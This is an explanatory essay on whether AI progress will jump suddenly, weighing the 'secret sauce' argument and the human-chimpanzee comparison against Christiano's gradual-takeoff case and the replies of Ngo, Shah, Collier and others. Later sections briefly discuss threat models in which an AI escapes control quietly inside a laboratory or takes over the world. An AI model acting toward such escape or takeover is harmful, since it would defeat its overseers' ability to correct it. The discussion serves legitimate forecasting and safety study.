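# Does one key insight, or the gap between chimpanzees and humans, show that AI progress will jump?

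## The two arguments and what counts as a sudden jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers expect AI to get there by improving at roughly its past pace or by speeding up gradually. Others expect a jump, in which a system appears that is far more capable than any before it. Two arguments for a jump recur in this debate.

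One argument is that general intelligence depends on a single idea, or a very few. Without the idea, researchers could build useful specialised systems but nothing general. Once somebody found it, general intelligence would follow quickly. People in the field call such an idea a "secret sauce", and the wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* lists "one algorithm" and "simple core algorithm" among its other names.

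The other argument concerns evolution. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and the two species' brains have the same main parts. Yet only humans have writing, medicine and spacecraft. If a small biological change made such a large difference, a small technical change might do the same for AI.

People often give the two arguments together, but neither depends on the other. Someone could think that human brains outdo chimpanzee brains through size alone, and expect AI to jump when developers build models a few times larger, even without a new idea. Someone else could believe in a secret sauce for reasons unrelated to apes. A secret sauce also doesn't guarantee a jump. If researchers find one when computing power is scarce, AI's ability may rise only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.

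### Measuring a jump

In its review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the research group AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress it equals.

Suppose the best score by a puzzle-solving program has long risen by 20 points a year and now stands at 1,000. Two years later, somebody releases a program that scores 1,400. The gain of 400 points equals 20 years of progress at the old rate. Only two years passed, so the discontinuity is 18 years. If the program had scored 1,040, it would have been on trend and the discontinuity would have been zero.

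In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019), a jump worth more than ten years of progress counts as substantial, and one worth more than a hundred years counts as large. The invented program's jump is easily big enough to count as substantial. The real chess programs that AI Impacts uses as an illustration made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years, which is too small to count.

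Because the method subtracts the years that actually passed, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of catching up does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts also excludes first appearances. For example, the first scooter raised the number of scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on that measure but not very informative.

The size of a jump also depends on what shape researchers judge the past trend to have. If the puzzle ratings had been growing by 2 per cent a year instead of 20 points a year, the same program would represent about 15 years of discontinuity instead of 18. The choice of curve can make a much larger difference. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times by between ten and a hundred years if the trend is read as linear or exponential, but never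 by more than ten years if it is read as a steeper, hyperbolic curve. AI Impacts therefore has a separate label, "robust", for cases that a researcher judges to be a clear break from an established trend.

The size of a discontinuity also doesn't show how important it is. If a measure usually rises by 0.1 percent a year, a sudden 5 percent improvement equals about 50 years of progress, but it may go almost unnoticed.

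### Sudden progress and fast progress

Takeoff is the transition from AI with moderate effects to AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff's speed doesn't determine whether it is discontinuous. If an AI system's ability had been doubling every month for some time and continued to do so, progress would be extremely fast but would not include a jump, because each new record would fall on the existing trend.

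In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows by nearly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. In a slow takeoff, growth would average about 19 per cent a year for four years before it reached 100 per cent in a single year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy.

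AI Impacts applied the same test to history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found such episodes only before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution does not count as a sudden jump by this standard.

"Slow" is a misleading word here, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced almost nothing, so total output had about doubled over those four years, and slightly more than doubled once ordinary growth is included. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though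 AI went from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output within five years.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a jump and does not think the intermediate period will happen. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the test, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly ended the world, in which case there would be no warning in economic statistics.

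### Technique, ability and effect

Much of the disagreement between the two men is about which kind of progress is supposed to be smooth. Progress can be in technique, measured ability, or effect, and one can jump without the others. Progress in technique means better methods and machinery. Progress in measured ability means better results on some task. Progress in effect means changes outside the laboratory, such as in economic output or military power.

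In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as an example of ability jumping while technique improved smoothly. Its designers added only a little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. An AI's effect on the world can also lag behind its ability for reasons unrelated to engineering. A safe self-driving car adds nothing to the economy while regulators keep it off the road, and an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months.

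An effect can also jump while its causes change smoothly. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (2025), part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses nuclear fission to explain this kind of threshold. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to slightly less than one more neutron, the reaction dies out. If adding a little uranium raises that average to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away.

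Christiano's case assumes that an AI's effect on the world stays fairly close to its ability, so that nearly-general AI causes nearly as much upheaval as general AI. Yudkowsky rejects this assumption, citing chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for what humans excel at, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness. Whoever is right, a smooth curve of test scores is evidence about ability and does not rule out a sudden effect. Conversely, Christiano's test would miss a jump in ability that regulation or secrecy kept out of the economy.

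### AI that improves AI

A third argument often gets mixed up with the other two. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently capable machine could build a better one, which could build a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats it as a problem about returns on investment, or how much cognitive ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve minds. The argument doesn't depend on a secret sauce or on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. It also does not necessarily lead to a discontinuity, as AI Impacts points out, because each step comes only a little faster than the one before. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes how an AI tool might do 1 per cent of the work of creating the next AI, later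 ones 2, 5 or 50 per cent, and an AGI, by definition, all of it. Christiano similarly argues that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Growth could then become very steep without departing from its trend. A discontinuity would require self-improvement to go from negligible to powerful in one step, and something else, such as a secret sauce, would have to cause that.

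### How the debate developed

The dispute took its modern form in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected a gradual transformation like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people contributing many technologies. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superhuman levels within hours to a few years. Hanson came to think they mainly disagreed about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. According to the forum LessWrong, they also debated live in June 2011, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014. The blog posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.

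*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* came out the same year. Yudkowsky wanted to stop trading analogies and analyze how much ability a given investment produces, but he still used human evolution as evidence. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, he suggested that the growth of our ancestors' brains shows rising returns to brain size, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. He warned against treating that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size.

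Two sceptical replies appeared in 2018. Christiano's essay set out the gradual view's economic test and its answer to the chimpanzee comparison. The AI Impacts review examined about a dozen arguments for a jump near AGI and found none convincing. It relied instead on the observation that large jumps are rare in technology generally, but still described the question as open. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

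Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, and the two then argued directly. Alexander, summarising the exchange, thought Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee comparison should not be treated as strong evidence. He also noticed that both sides kept choosing historical examples that suited them. Yudkowsky used nuclear bombs and Bitcoin, and Christiano used ships and chess engines.

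Both arguments reappeared in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the evolutionary one as a claim about thresholds. They wrote that our ancestors' brains grew bigger and better in small steps, and that at some point a vast gap in achievement opened up. They argued that nobody knows where the corresponding point lies for AI, or which "missing piece" might take a system past it.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is a more recent defender of the secret-sauce argument. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered and that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, do not have it. He estimates that once a system built on that core does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most two calendar years. Superintelligence here means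 AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field. His argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks the decisive change will already have happened by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to speed things up. His numbers, which he presents as guesses, rest on the belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he states without defending.

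### Why a jump would matter

A gradual takeoff would be visible, so developers could test systems slightly less capable than people and learn from their failures. Governments would have time to respond, though with so many companies and states involved, nobody would really be in charge. Alexander explains that in a sudden takeoff, safety methods would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever built the first system to make the jump would control what followed. Strategists call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower every rival. AI Impacts considers that outcome arguably impossible without a large discontinuity, so the value of preparing for it depends heavily on how likely a discontinuity is.

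Some doubt that the answer would change much. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that settling the question would have few implications for safety research, since even Christiano's gradual path is much faster than any mainstream forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it came quickly or slowly. For them, a possible threshold matters for timing. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they argue that AI could get out of control quietly, inside one laboratory, with no earlier accident to alert anybody.

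The amount of warning still differs greatly. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test includes at least four years in which the economy is visibly doubling, whereas Byrnes thinks a single training run might take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

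## The human-chimpanzee argument and the reply that evolution had a different target

Christiano expects gradual progress, but he considers the human-chimpanzee argument the best one for a fast takeoff. He thinks the argument fails because evolution was selecting for the wrong things. It comes in two versions, and his reply affects them differently.

### Yudkowsky's version

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff, Yudkowsky started from how little evolution had to change to produce people. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

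1. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added fairly few between our chimpanzee-like ancestors and us.
2. Those ancestors had only genes that had helped apes live as apes.
3. Humans can nevertheless do nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ape does.
4. Natural selection can't have prepared us for each of these subjects separately, because nobody practised them until recently.
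5. The small genetic addition must therefore have brought many abilities at once.
6. So it is possible to make a mind far more general by changing it slightly, and AI developers could come across a change like that.

Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear power plant. The people who built the first one had brains shaped by selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. They also relied on a great deal of knowledge and method that required no new genes, which is why the last stage of progress toward the plant was so fast by evolutionary standards.

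Christiano disputes little in steps 1 to 5, which concern the past. Step 6 establishes only a possibility. For AI to jump, developers would also have to reach the general design before less general AI transforms the economy. Yudkowsky thinks they probably will, partly because he expects regulation to keep the less general systems from having much effect.

### The 2025 version

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on genes and more on the contrast between a gradual cause and an abrupt result:

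1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering.
2. Our ancestors' brains became larger and better in small steps.
3. A huge gap in achievement then opened up quickly by evolutionary standards.
4. A gradual cause had an abrupt effect, so intelligence probably has at least one threshold.
5. If brains have a threshold, AI probably has one too.

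The underlying change is smooth in this version of the argument, so evidence that brains grew steadily would not refute it. A critic has to dispute step 4, by explaining the abrupt effect differently, or dispute step 5.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give reasons to be careful with step 5. Language and science may have been turning points for our ancestors, but AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start, so they may never go through the same transitions. AI may also be held back by weaknesses that early humans didn't have, such as poor long-term memory, and could improve sharply once somebody fixes them. So if AI has a threshold, the human one is a poor guide to where it is.

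They also suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, since a human brain is roughly that much larger than a chimpanzee's. A developer could pass such a threshold within one generation of models. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, which is more than three fourfold increases. But language models have already grown fourfold several times without a takeoff, so growing by the same proportion as the human brain is evidently not enough by itself.

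### How a threshold works

To illustrate the comparison with nuclear fission, suppose a pile of uranium contains a million neutrons, and each leads on average to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation. After 1,000 generations, about 43 neutrons remain. If the average is 1.01 instead, there are about 21 billion. Raising the average by about 2 per cent makes the final population almost 500 million times larger.

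Raising the factor from 0.97 to 0.99 would have been just as big a step, but the reaction dies out at both values. Somebody who recorded only the pile's heat would see almost no change for a long time and then a runaway reaction. They could predict the runaway by also recording the multiplication factor, which rises steadily. That prediction is possible because physicists know that the critical value is one, whereas researchers have no such figure for intelligence.

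Neutrons behave this way because each generation produces the next, so a small advantage compounds. The number of generations matters as much as the size of the advantage. In 2021 Yudkowsky used factors of 0.999 and 1.001 per generation. After 1,000 generations, the first shrinks a population to 37 per cent of its original size, and the second increases it to 2.7 times that size. The contrast takes about 10,000 generations to become as extreme as in the first example. Anyone who applies the comparison to minds therefore has to say what is compounding and how fast. Yudkowsky's examples for humans are writing and science, which made further discoveries easier.

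A threshold can also arise without feedback. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several human abilities may each have had to become good enough before the combination worked. Suppose a job has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A worker who gets each step right half the time finishes about one job in a thousand. At 90 per cent per step, the worker finishes 35 per cent of jobs, and at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent. Results again improve suddenly, but then level off.

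This second kind of threshold may matter less for AI than for animals. An animal has to survive on its own abilities, but Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that people can supply the abilities an AI lacks. An AI that does seven of the ten steps well is already worth paying for if a person does the other three.

### The selection-target reply

Christiano accepts that human achievement jumped. He disputes the reason, and his reply has five steps:

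1. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce in its present surroundings. For a chimpanzee, that has little to do with inventing technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge over generations.
2. There may therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at those things but that selection never favoured.
3. A trait that selection ignores can stay the same for a very long time and then change abruptly, either as a side effect of something else or because new surroundings make it valuable.
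4. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they adopt simple changes that make AI more useful as they find them.
5. The usefulness of AI should therefore grow fairly smoothly, even though human achievement did not.

Imagine a car maker that cares only about speed for fifty years, and whose cars stay equally loud throughout. Then a new law limits noise, and the company fits silencers that make its cars 80 per cent quieter within a year. A graph of noise would show an enormous jump because the company had only just started trying to reduce noise, not because quietness has a hidden threshold. The company could have fitted silencers at any time. If it had cared about noise from the start, it would have fitted a crude silencer early on and improved it gradually.

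Christiano gives two reasons why evolution could fail to select for something as valuable as science. First, a skill gains no advantage today from benefits to an animal's distant descendants, however large. Second, selection acts mainly on individuals, while the benefits of shared knowledge go mostly to groups, so an individual ape gains very little by passing on what it knows. Evolution was never selecting for the ability of human groups to dominate the planet.

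AI Impacts notes that, if this is right, someone who selected for human-like success could make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. Christiano even finds it conceivable that a mind only as clever as a crow would outdo people at science and engineering if it were designed for them. An AI as sophisticated as a chimpanzee would then be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and developers would have a valuable product long before they matched the human brain.

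AI Impacts also doubts that humans jumped on the measure that evolution was selecting for. If that measure is short-term physical and social success, humans may not be much further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were of less successful animals. To test the reply, researchers could look for mental abilities in which individual humans are vastly better than apes, and ask whether evolution was selecting for those abilities, perhaps indirectly. If evolution had been selecting for them all along and they still jumped, that would count against Christiano's explanation.

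Evolution and AI development differ in more than selection pressure. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasises that when a generation of animals dies, nearly everything its members learned is lost, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits remains. Like Christiano, Pope attributes the human jump to a cause peculiar to evolution, but he identifies a different one.

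### How much the human case can still prove

Christiano also says that the prior probability of his story sets an upper limit on how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the human jump. The prior probability is how likely someone thinks the story is before taking the jump into account.

Suppose that before considering human evolution, you think there is a 20 per cent chance that intelligence has an inherent threshold, meaning one that would affect AI as well as brains. If it does, you think there is a 90 per cent chance that human evolution would include a jump. If it doesn't, a jump could still happen in the way Christiano describes, and you give that a 50 per cent chance.

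Out of 1,000 worlds that fit these beliefs, intelligence would have a threshold in 200, and humans would jump in 180 of those. Humans would also jump in 400 of the 800 worlds without a threshold. That makes 580 worlds in which humans jump, and 180 of them have a threshold. Since we know that humans did jump, the probability of a threshold rises from 20 per cent to 31 per cent.

If you give Christiano's story only a 5 per cent chance, humans jump in 40 of the 800 worlds without a threshold. The probability of a threshold is then 82 per cent, because 180 of the 220 worlds where humans jump have one.

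| Prior probability of Christiano's story | Probability of a threshold, given the human jump |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 82 per cent |

Even if a threshold made a jump certain, the human case could multiply the odds of a threshold by at most two if the story's prior probability is 50 per cent, and by at most twenty if it is 5 per cent.

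These percentages are only illustrations, but they show that the reply can be partly right. The human case remains some evidence for a threshold unless Christiano's story predicts the jump just as well as a threshold does. The percentages also show where the disagreement lies. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often have low priors, which would put him near the bottom of the table.

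We could estimate the prior by looking for other cases in which evolution missed something valuable for a long time and then changed abruptly. Ngo suggests multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He also considers invasive species and runaway sexual selection, but thinks these are better described as changes in what selection favours. Those two examples still give Christiano some support, because his account includes such changes. But we can't tell from a few striking examples whether the prior should be 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

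### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky objects that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small addition to an ape produced the human mind, which can handle subjects no ape ever encountered. Such a design is therefore possible, and developers might find one.

Christiano can agree with all of this, since his own reply assumes that simple and powerful changes exist. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens when developers find them. Christiano expects developers to find general methods early, while the rest of their systems are still crude, so that the first general AI is weaker than a person. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true", but he adds that a developer could give the weak system a hundred times more computing power, and that the result might not take five years to become dangerous. The dispute is then about how quickly a crude general system would improve, and the chimpanzee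 comparison is little help with that because nobody could make an ape's brain a hundred times larger.

Yudkowsky also concedes that generality should develop somewhat differently when people deliberately try to produce it. His examples in 2021 were MuZero, a program that learned to play many games, and GPT-3, which could write about almost anything. He thought both were less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better than one at a wide range of tasks. Evolution never produced a mind like that. This somewhat supports Christiano's view, because it means AI can become useful without first passing through a stage where it is as unproductive as an ape. Yudkowsky answers that a different path may still include a jump.

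Yudkowsky also objects that Christiano never supplies an input-output curve, which would relate inputs such as brain size or research effort to outputs such as ability or effect on the world. He wants Christiano to say what the curve was for human evolution and how it would change when developers select for usefulness. He complains that Christiano instead points out that circumstances are different and then goes back to assuming that progress is smooth, which Yudkowsky calls an argument from ignorance.

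Yudkowsky thinks a reason to distrust one piece of evidence for a jump has been mistaken for evidence against a jump. He is right that the two are different, so Christiano's case against a jump has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the history of other technologies and from the rewards for making any improvement that people will pay for. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't supply a curve for AI progress either. By his own description, his earlier work on the subject used history to put a lower bound on the curve, which leaves its shape open.

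### Small steps and steep ground

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects by treating every possible mind as a point on a map, with height representing intelligence. Evolution crosses the map in small steps because children differ only slightly from their parents. If intelligence rose sharply despite the small steps, the ground there must be steep, whatever evolution was selecting for. A walker who always takes the steepest way uphill will probably meet more cliffs than one who wanders, so selecting directly for intelligence could make jumps more likely, which is the opposite of what Christiano concludes.

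The weak point is the word "sharply". Seven million years is almost 300,000 generations if each lasts 25 years. A climb spread over that many steps can be quick by geological standards without being steep anywhere. A reader who commented on the essay suggested that evolution may have had no consistent direction on intelligence until quite recently, and then increased it at a steady rate. In that case the human record would be little evidence about AI in either direction. The essay itself claims only that evolution is weak evidence for a jump.

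It also questions whether AI developers select for intelligence. They have mostly selected for narrow substitutes, such as skill at a particular game, because nobody has a good overall measure of intelligence. Ngo develops this doubt much further.

### Ngo's two questions

Ngo thinks Christiano's reply depends on the answers to two questions:

- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? Ngo puts the chance at 50 per cent.
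- Will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? He puts the chance at 30 per cent.

Ngo asks about culture because intellectual work depends heavily on learning from other people, and because a primitive form of culture is easier to imagine than a primitive form of science. If the reply requires a yes to both questions, and the answers are independent, it has only a 15 per cent chance of being right. Ngo does not draw that conclusion. The questions are closely connected, so multiplying the two numbers is too simple, and he describes the questions as very hard to make precise. He says writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

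On the first question, he considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He puts 40 per cent on advanced culture being of little use to an animal whose other mental and social skills are below the human level, 45 per cent on it being useful but not directly favoured by selection, and 15 per cent on it being too complex for such an animal to acquire.

Only the 45 per cent explanation fits Christiano's reply well. If culture is instead useless or out of reach until other skills are in place, even a breeder who selected for culture from the beginning would see little progress at first and a lot later. Ngo's example is copying accuracy. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the skill passes through about twice as many learners, on average, before someone gets it wrong. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make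 culture much more valuable.

The explanation that favours Christiano also has a difficulty. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. Such problems could have kept selection from favouring early forms of culture. But altruistic behaviour faces similar problems and still evolved in many species, perhaps because it began among relatives. If early culture would have been even more useful, it is hard to see why it didn't spread the same way. Ngo still finds the explanation plausible because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees for culture and getting useful results within a few thousand years.

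### Do developers select for usefulness?

Ngo is more doubtful about the second question. Researchers sometimes overlook good ideas for a long time. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book critical of early neural networks, AI researchers dismissed an approach that later became the field's main method. Ngo also suspects that a scientist who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

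Overlooking an idea for a long time matters more when computing power keeps getting cheaper. If new ideas mainly replace computing power, cheap hardware will reduce the effect of a late discovery. If they mainly make better use of it, a late discovery will have a larger effect because there is more hardware to apply it to. Ngo thinks AI used to be closer to the first case and may have moved towards the second, though he is very uncertain about this.

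His most serious objection concerns how developers build modern AI. They choose a goal, and an automatic training procedure adjusts a neural network until it does well at that goal, so they don't design the network's inner workings themselves. But the abilities developers want may be hard to measure or reward, so they may train AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope that broader skills develop along the way. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and its more general skills were a by-product.

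Christiano argues that traits can change abruptly when selection doesn't act on them. If AI training doesn't select for general ability, then general ability may also change abruptly, and his argument could be used to support a jump in AI progress.

Christiano offers a partial answer. He accepts that such abrupt changes often occur while a single system is being trained, but he says they don't occur across the AI field as a whole. Training may reward only the prediction of text, but developers also compare finished systems and build on the more useful ones. If a system suddenly learned arithmetic halfway through its training, that would be a jump for the field only if nobody had already built a system that did arithmetic nearly as well.

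Ngo agrees that this may describe the past. But he expects that the gap between what developers reward and what they get will become a bigger problem as AI systems apply their skills more widely and in ways that developers understand less well. This forecast matters because Christiano's reply depends on developers recognising slightly better systems and building on them, so it is weakest where an important ability appears unplanned.

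### Shah's answer

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had misunderstood the reply. Ngo had written as if evolution had overlooked culture and developers might make a similar mistake. Shah answered that evolution had not been selecting for culture, so its ability to find improvements was irrelevant.

He compared it to a physics student who, after years of study, takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the student's ability would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics. Because the student had been trying to learn physics, nobody would say they had spent years making a mistake about how to learn algebra.

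Shah argued that developers could therefore be just as bad as evolution at finding improvements and still make continuous progress, provided that they judged their systems by how useful they were. He also thought it odd to expect more jumps from less capable researchers, because fundamental insights can cause jumps, as they did with nuclear weapons, and more capable researchers find more of them.

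Ngo replied that he was worried researchers would be slow, not that they would be hopeless. If they take years to notice a breakthrough within their reach, an overhang of unused computing power builds up, which people can exploit as soon as somebody finds the breakthrough. He also thought the two descriptions of evolution were nearly equivalent. Culture eventually helps a species reproduce, so one can say either that evolution wasn't selecting for culture or that it was selecting badly for reproduction.

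Shah was not persuaded. He asked Ngo whether a single monkey with a mutation that gave it slightly more culture would have more offspring. If not, selection could not have favoured the mutation, however much culture might have helped the monkey's descendants a million years later.

Shah and Ngo came closest to a clear disagreement over a thought experiment. Suppose somebody breeds monkeys, always choosing the ones that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than ours was, at least if the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would look fairly similar to ours.

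Nobody can run that experiment, so neither opinion is likely to be tested. Whether developers are selecting AI for intelligence is a more practical question. Shah said he would find a jump much more believable if Ngo could show that they are not. Ngo tries to show this with his argument about tasks that are easy to score, at least for the training of individual systems. Shah's point about the target still stands, but it defends the gradual view only if developers really are aiming for usefulness.

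### Does the case for danger need a threshold?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be fatal however fast takeoff is. Their case in *If Anyone Builds It* requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, not that it crosses a threshold. If Christiano is right about chimpanzees, Yudkowsky and Soares lose a reason to expect little warning but keep the rest of their case.

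Clara Collier disagrees in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. Collier thinks this makes sense only if the superintelligence is radically different from every earlier system. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, researchers can learn from weaker systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones.

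In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms agrees with Collier that experience with weaker systems would help. But he argues that however gradual progress is, some AI will be the first able to take over the world, and people will not have practised on one that could. He also points out that the book's takeover story deliberately uses an AI that cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control.

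In her response, Collier withdrew the suggestion that the book depends on an extreme intelligence explosion, but still held that it depends on a large discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. She agreed that the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone is unacceptably high, and said she objected to the book's certainty. She thought gradual progress would not guarantee safety but would give people a real chance of achieving it.

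## The argument from a single missing insight

Comparing apes with people can show, at best, that a small change may make a mind far more general. Believers in a secret sauce add that AI researchers still lack one particular idea, and that AI will become general soon after somebody has it. In a passage that appears on *Secret sauce for intelligence*, Hanson accepts that if one or two unexpected insights were enough for a very capable AGI, a small team might build it and stay ahead of everyone else for long enough to matter. But he disputes how many insights it will take and how much each will improve AI.

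### Four claims in one

People who talk about a secret sauce usually have several of these claims in mind:

- Intelligence is simple, in the sense that a short program could produce it.
- Researchers need only a few more insights.
- The last of those insights will bring most of the value.
- AI's ability will jump when somebody finds it.

Only the claim about a jump concerns takeoff, and someone could accept the other three and still reject it.

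Even if intelligence is simple, we may already have found the method for building it. AI Impacts mentions the view that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is that simple method. Developers would then need only more hardware and some adjustments, so no remaining discovery would cause a jump. If a few insights are still missing, the last one need not be the most valuable, since it might only make AGI cheaper to run.

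Even an insight that brings most of the value can bring it slowly. Suppose a new idea will eventually cut the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model by a factor of 1,000. If engineers need a year to achieve each halving, the full reduction will take about ten years. The whole gain would come from one idea, but AI would still have improved at a steady pace.

The wiki distinguishes a "secret sauce", which is a big breakthrough, from a "missing gear", which is a minor change that makes the rest of the system work. A missing gear could also cause AI progress to jump, even if intelligence is complicated and took thousands of insights to build.

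Anyone who predicts a jump from a missing insight must also assume that the insight will work well almost as soon as somebody has it, and that the resources to exploit it will already be there.

### Overhang

Ngo worried that an overhang of unused computing power would make a late discovery more abrupt. For example, the right idea might make it possible to train a mind as able as a person with 10²² operations. If somebody has the idea when the largest affordable training run is 10¹⁹ operations, they can build only toy systems, which will improve gradually as hardware gets cheaper. If nobody has it until developers are doing runs of 10²⁵ operations, progress will jump, because the discoverer can train a human-level system straight away and then another with a thousand times as much computing power.

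AI Impacts thinks a hardware overhang could not cause a jump by itself. If extra hardware is a cheap way to get better results, developers will already be using a great deal of it by the time they reach any given level of ability. They would have left it unused only if the chance to use it had appeared suddenly, for instance because someone had just found a missing algorithm.

AI Impacts gives a similar answer to people who expect a jump because an AGI, once trained, is easy to copy. A new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse player. Copying can make a jump larger, but something else has to start it. The argument from a missing insight therefore depends on whether an important insight is missing and, if so, why nobody has found it yet.

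### Reasons to think intelligence is simple

One reason is the size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, which comes to about 750 megabytes. Whatever the brain doesn't learn during life has to fit into that space, along with the instructions for every other organ. Much of the genome also seems to do nothing. One reader of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that only about one megabyte codes for the brain, roughly the text of a long novel.

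That limits how much information there is to find, but it doesn't show that the information is a single idea or that it is easy to find. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the same essay, pointed out that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations. Even a very short program can be extremely hard to find, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different 100-byte files.

Another reason is that human intelligence seems to have evolved quickly, and a blind process that produces something quickly probably didn't need many lucky steps. But only the last stretch, from ape to human, was quick. Animals had been evolving brains for hundreds of millions of years before that, and Yudkowsky himself calls chimpanzees "insanely complicated". The speed of the last stretch is some evidence that the final change was small, but much weaker evidence that the whole design is simple.

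People also learn farming, algebra and rocketry with the same brain, though none of these existed when it evolved. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, explains this. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, run across about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he considers it the key to human intelligence.

But a method that serves many tasks can have many parts. *Secret sauce for intelligence* takes a definition of general intelligence from the website Arbital that attributes human generality to an unknown number of new mental algorithms, along with improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources. Byrnes notes that the cortex works with other structures, such as the thalamus and basal ganglia. A simple core can also take a long time to develop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says that a 30-page guide could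 convey the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get from the early versions to the current ones.

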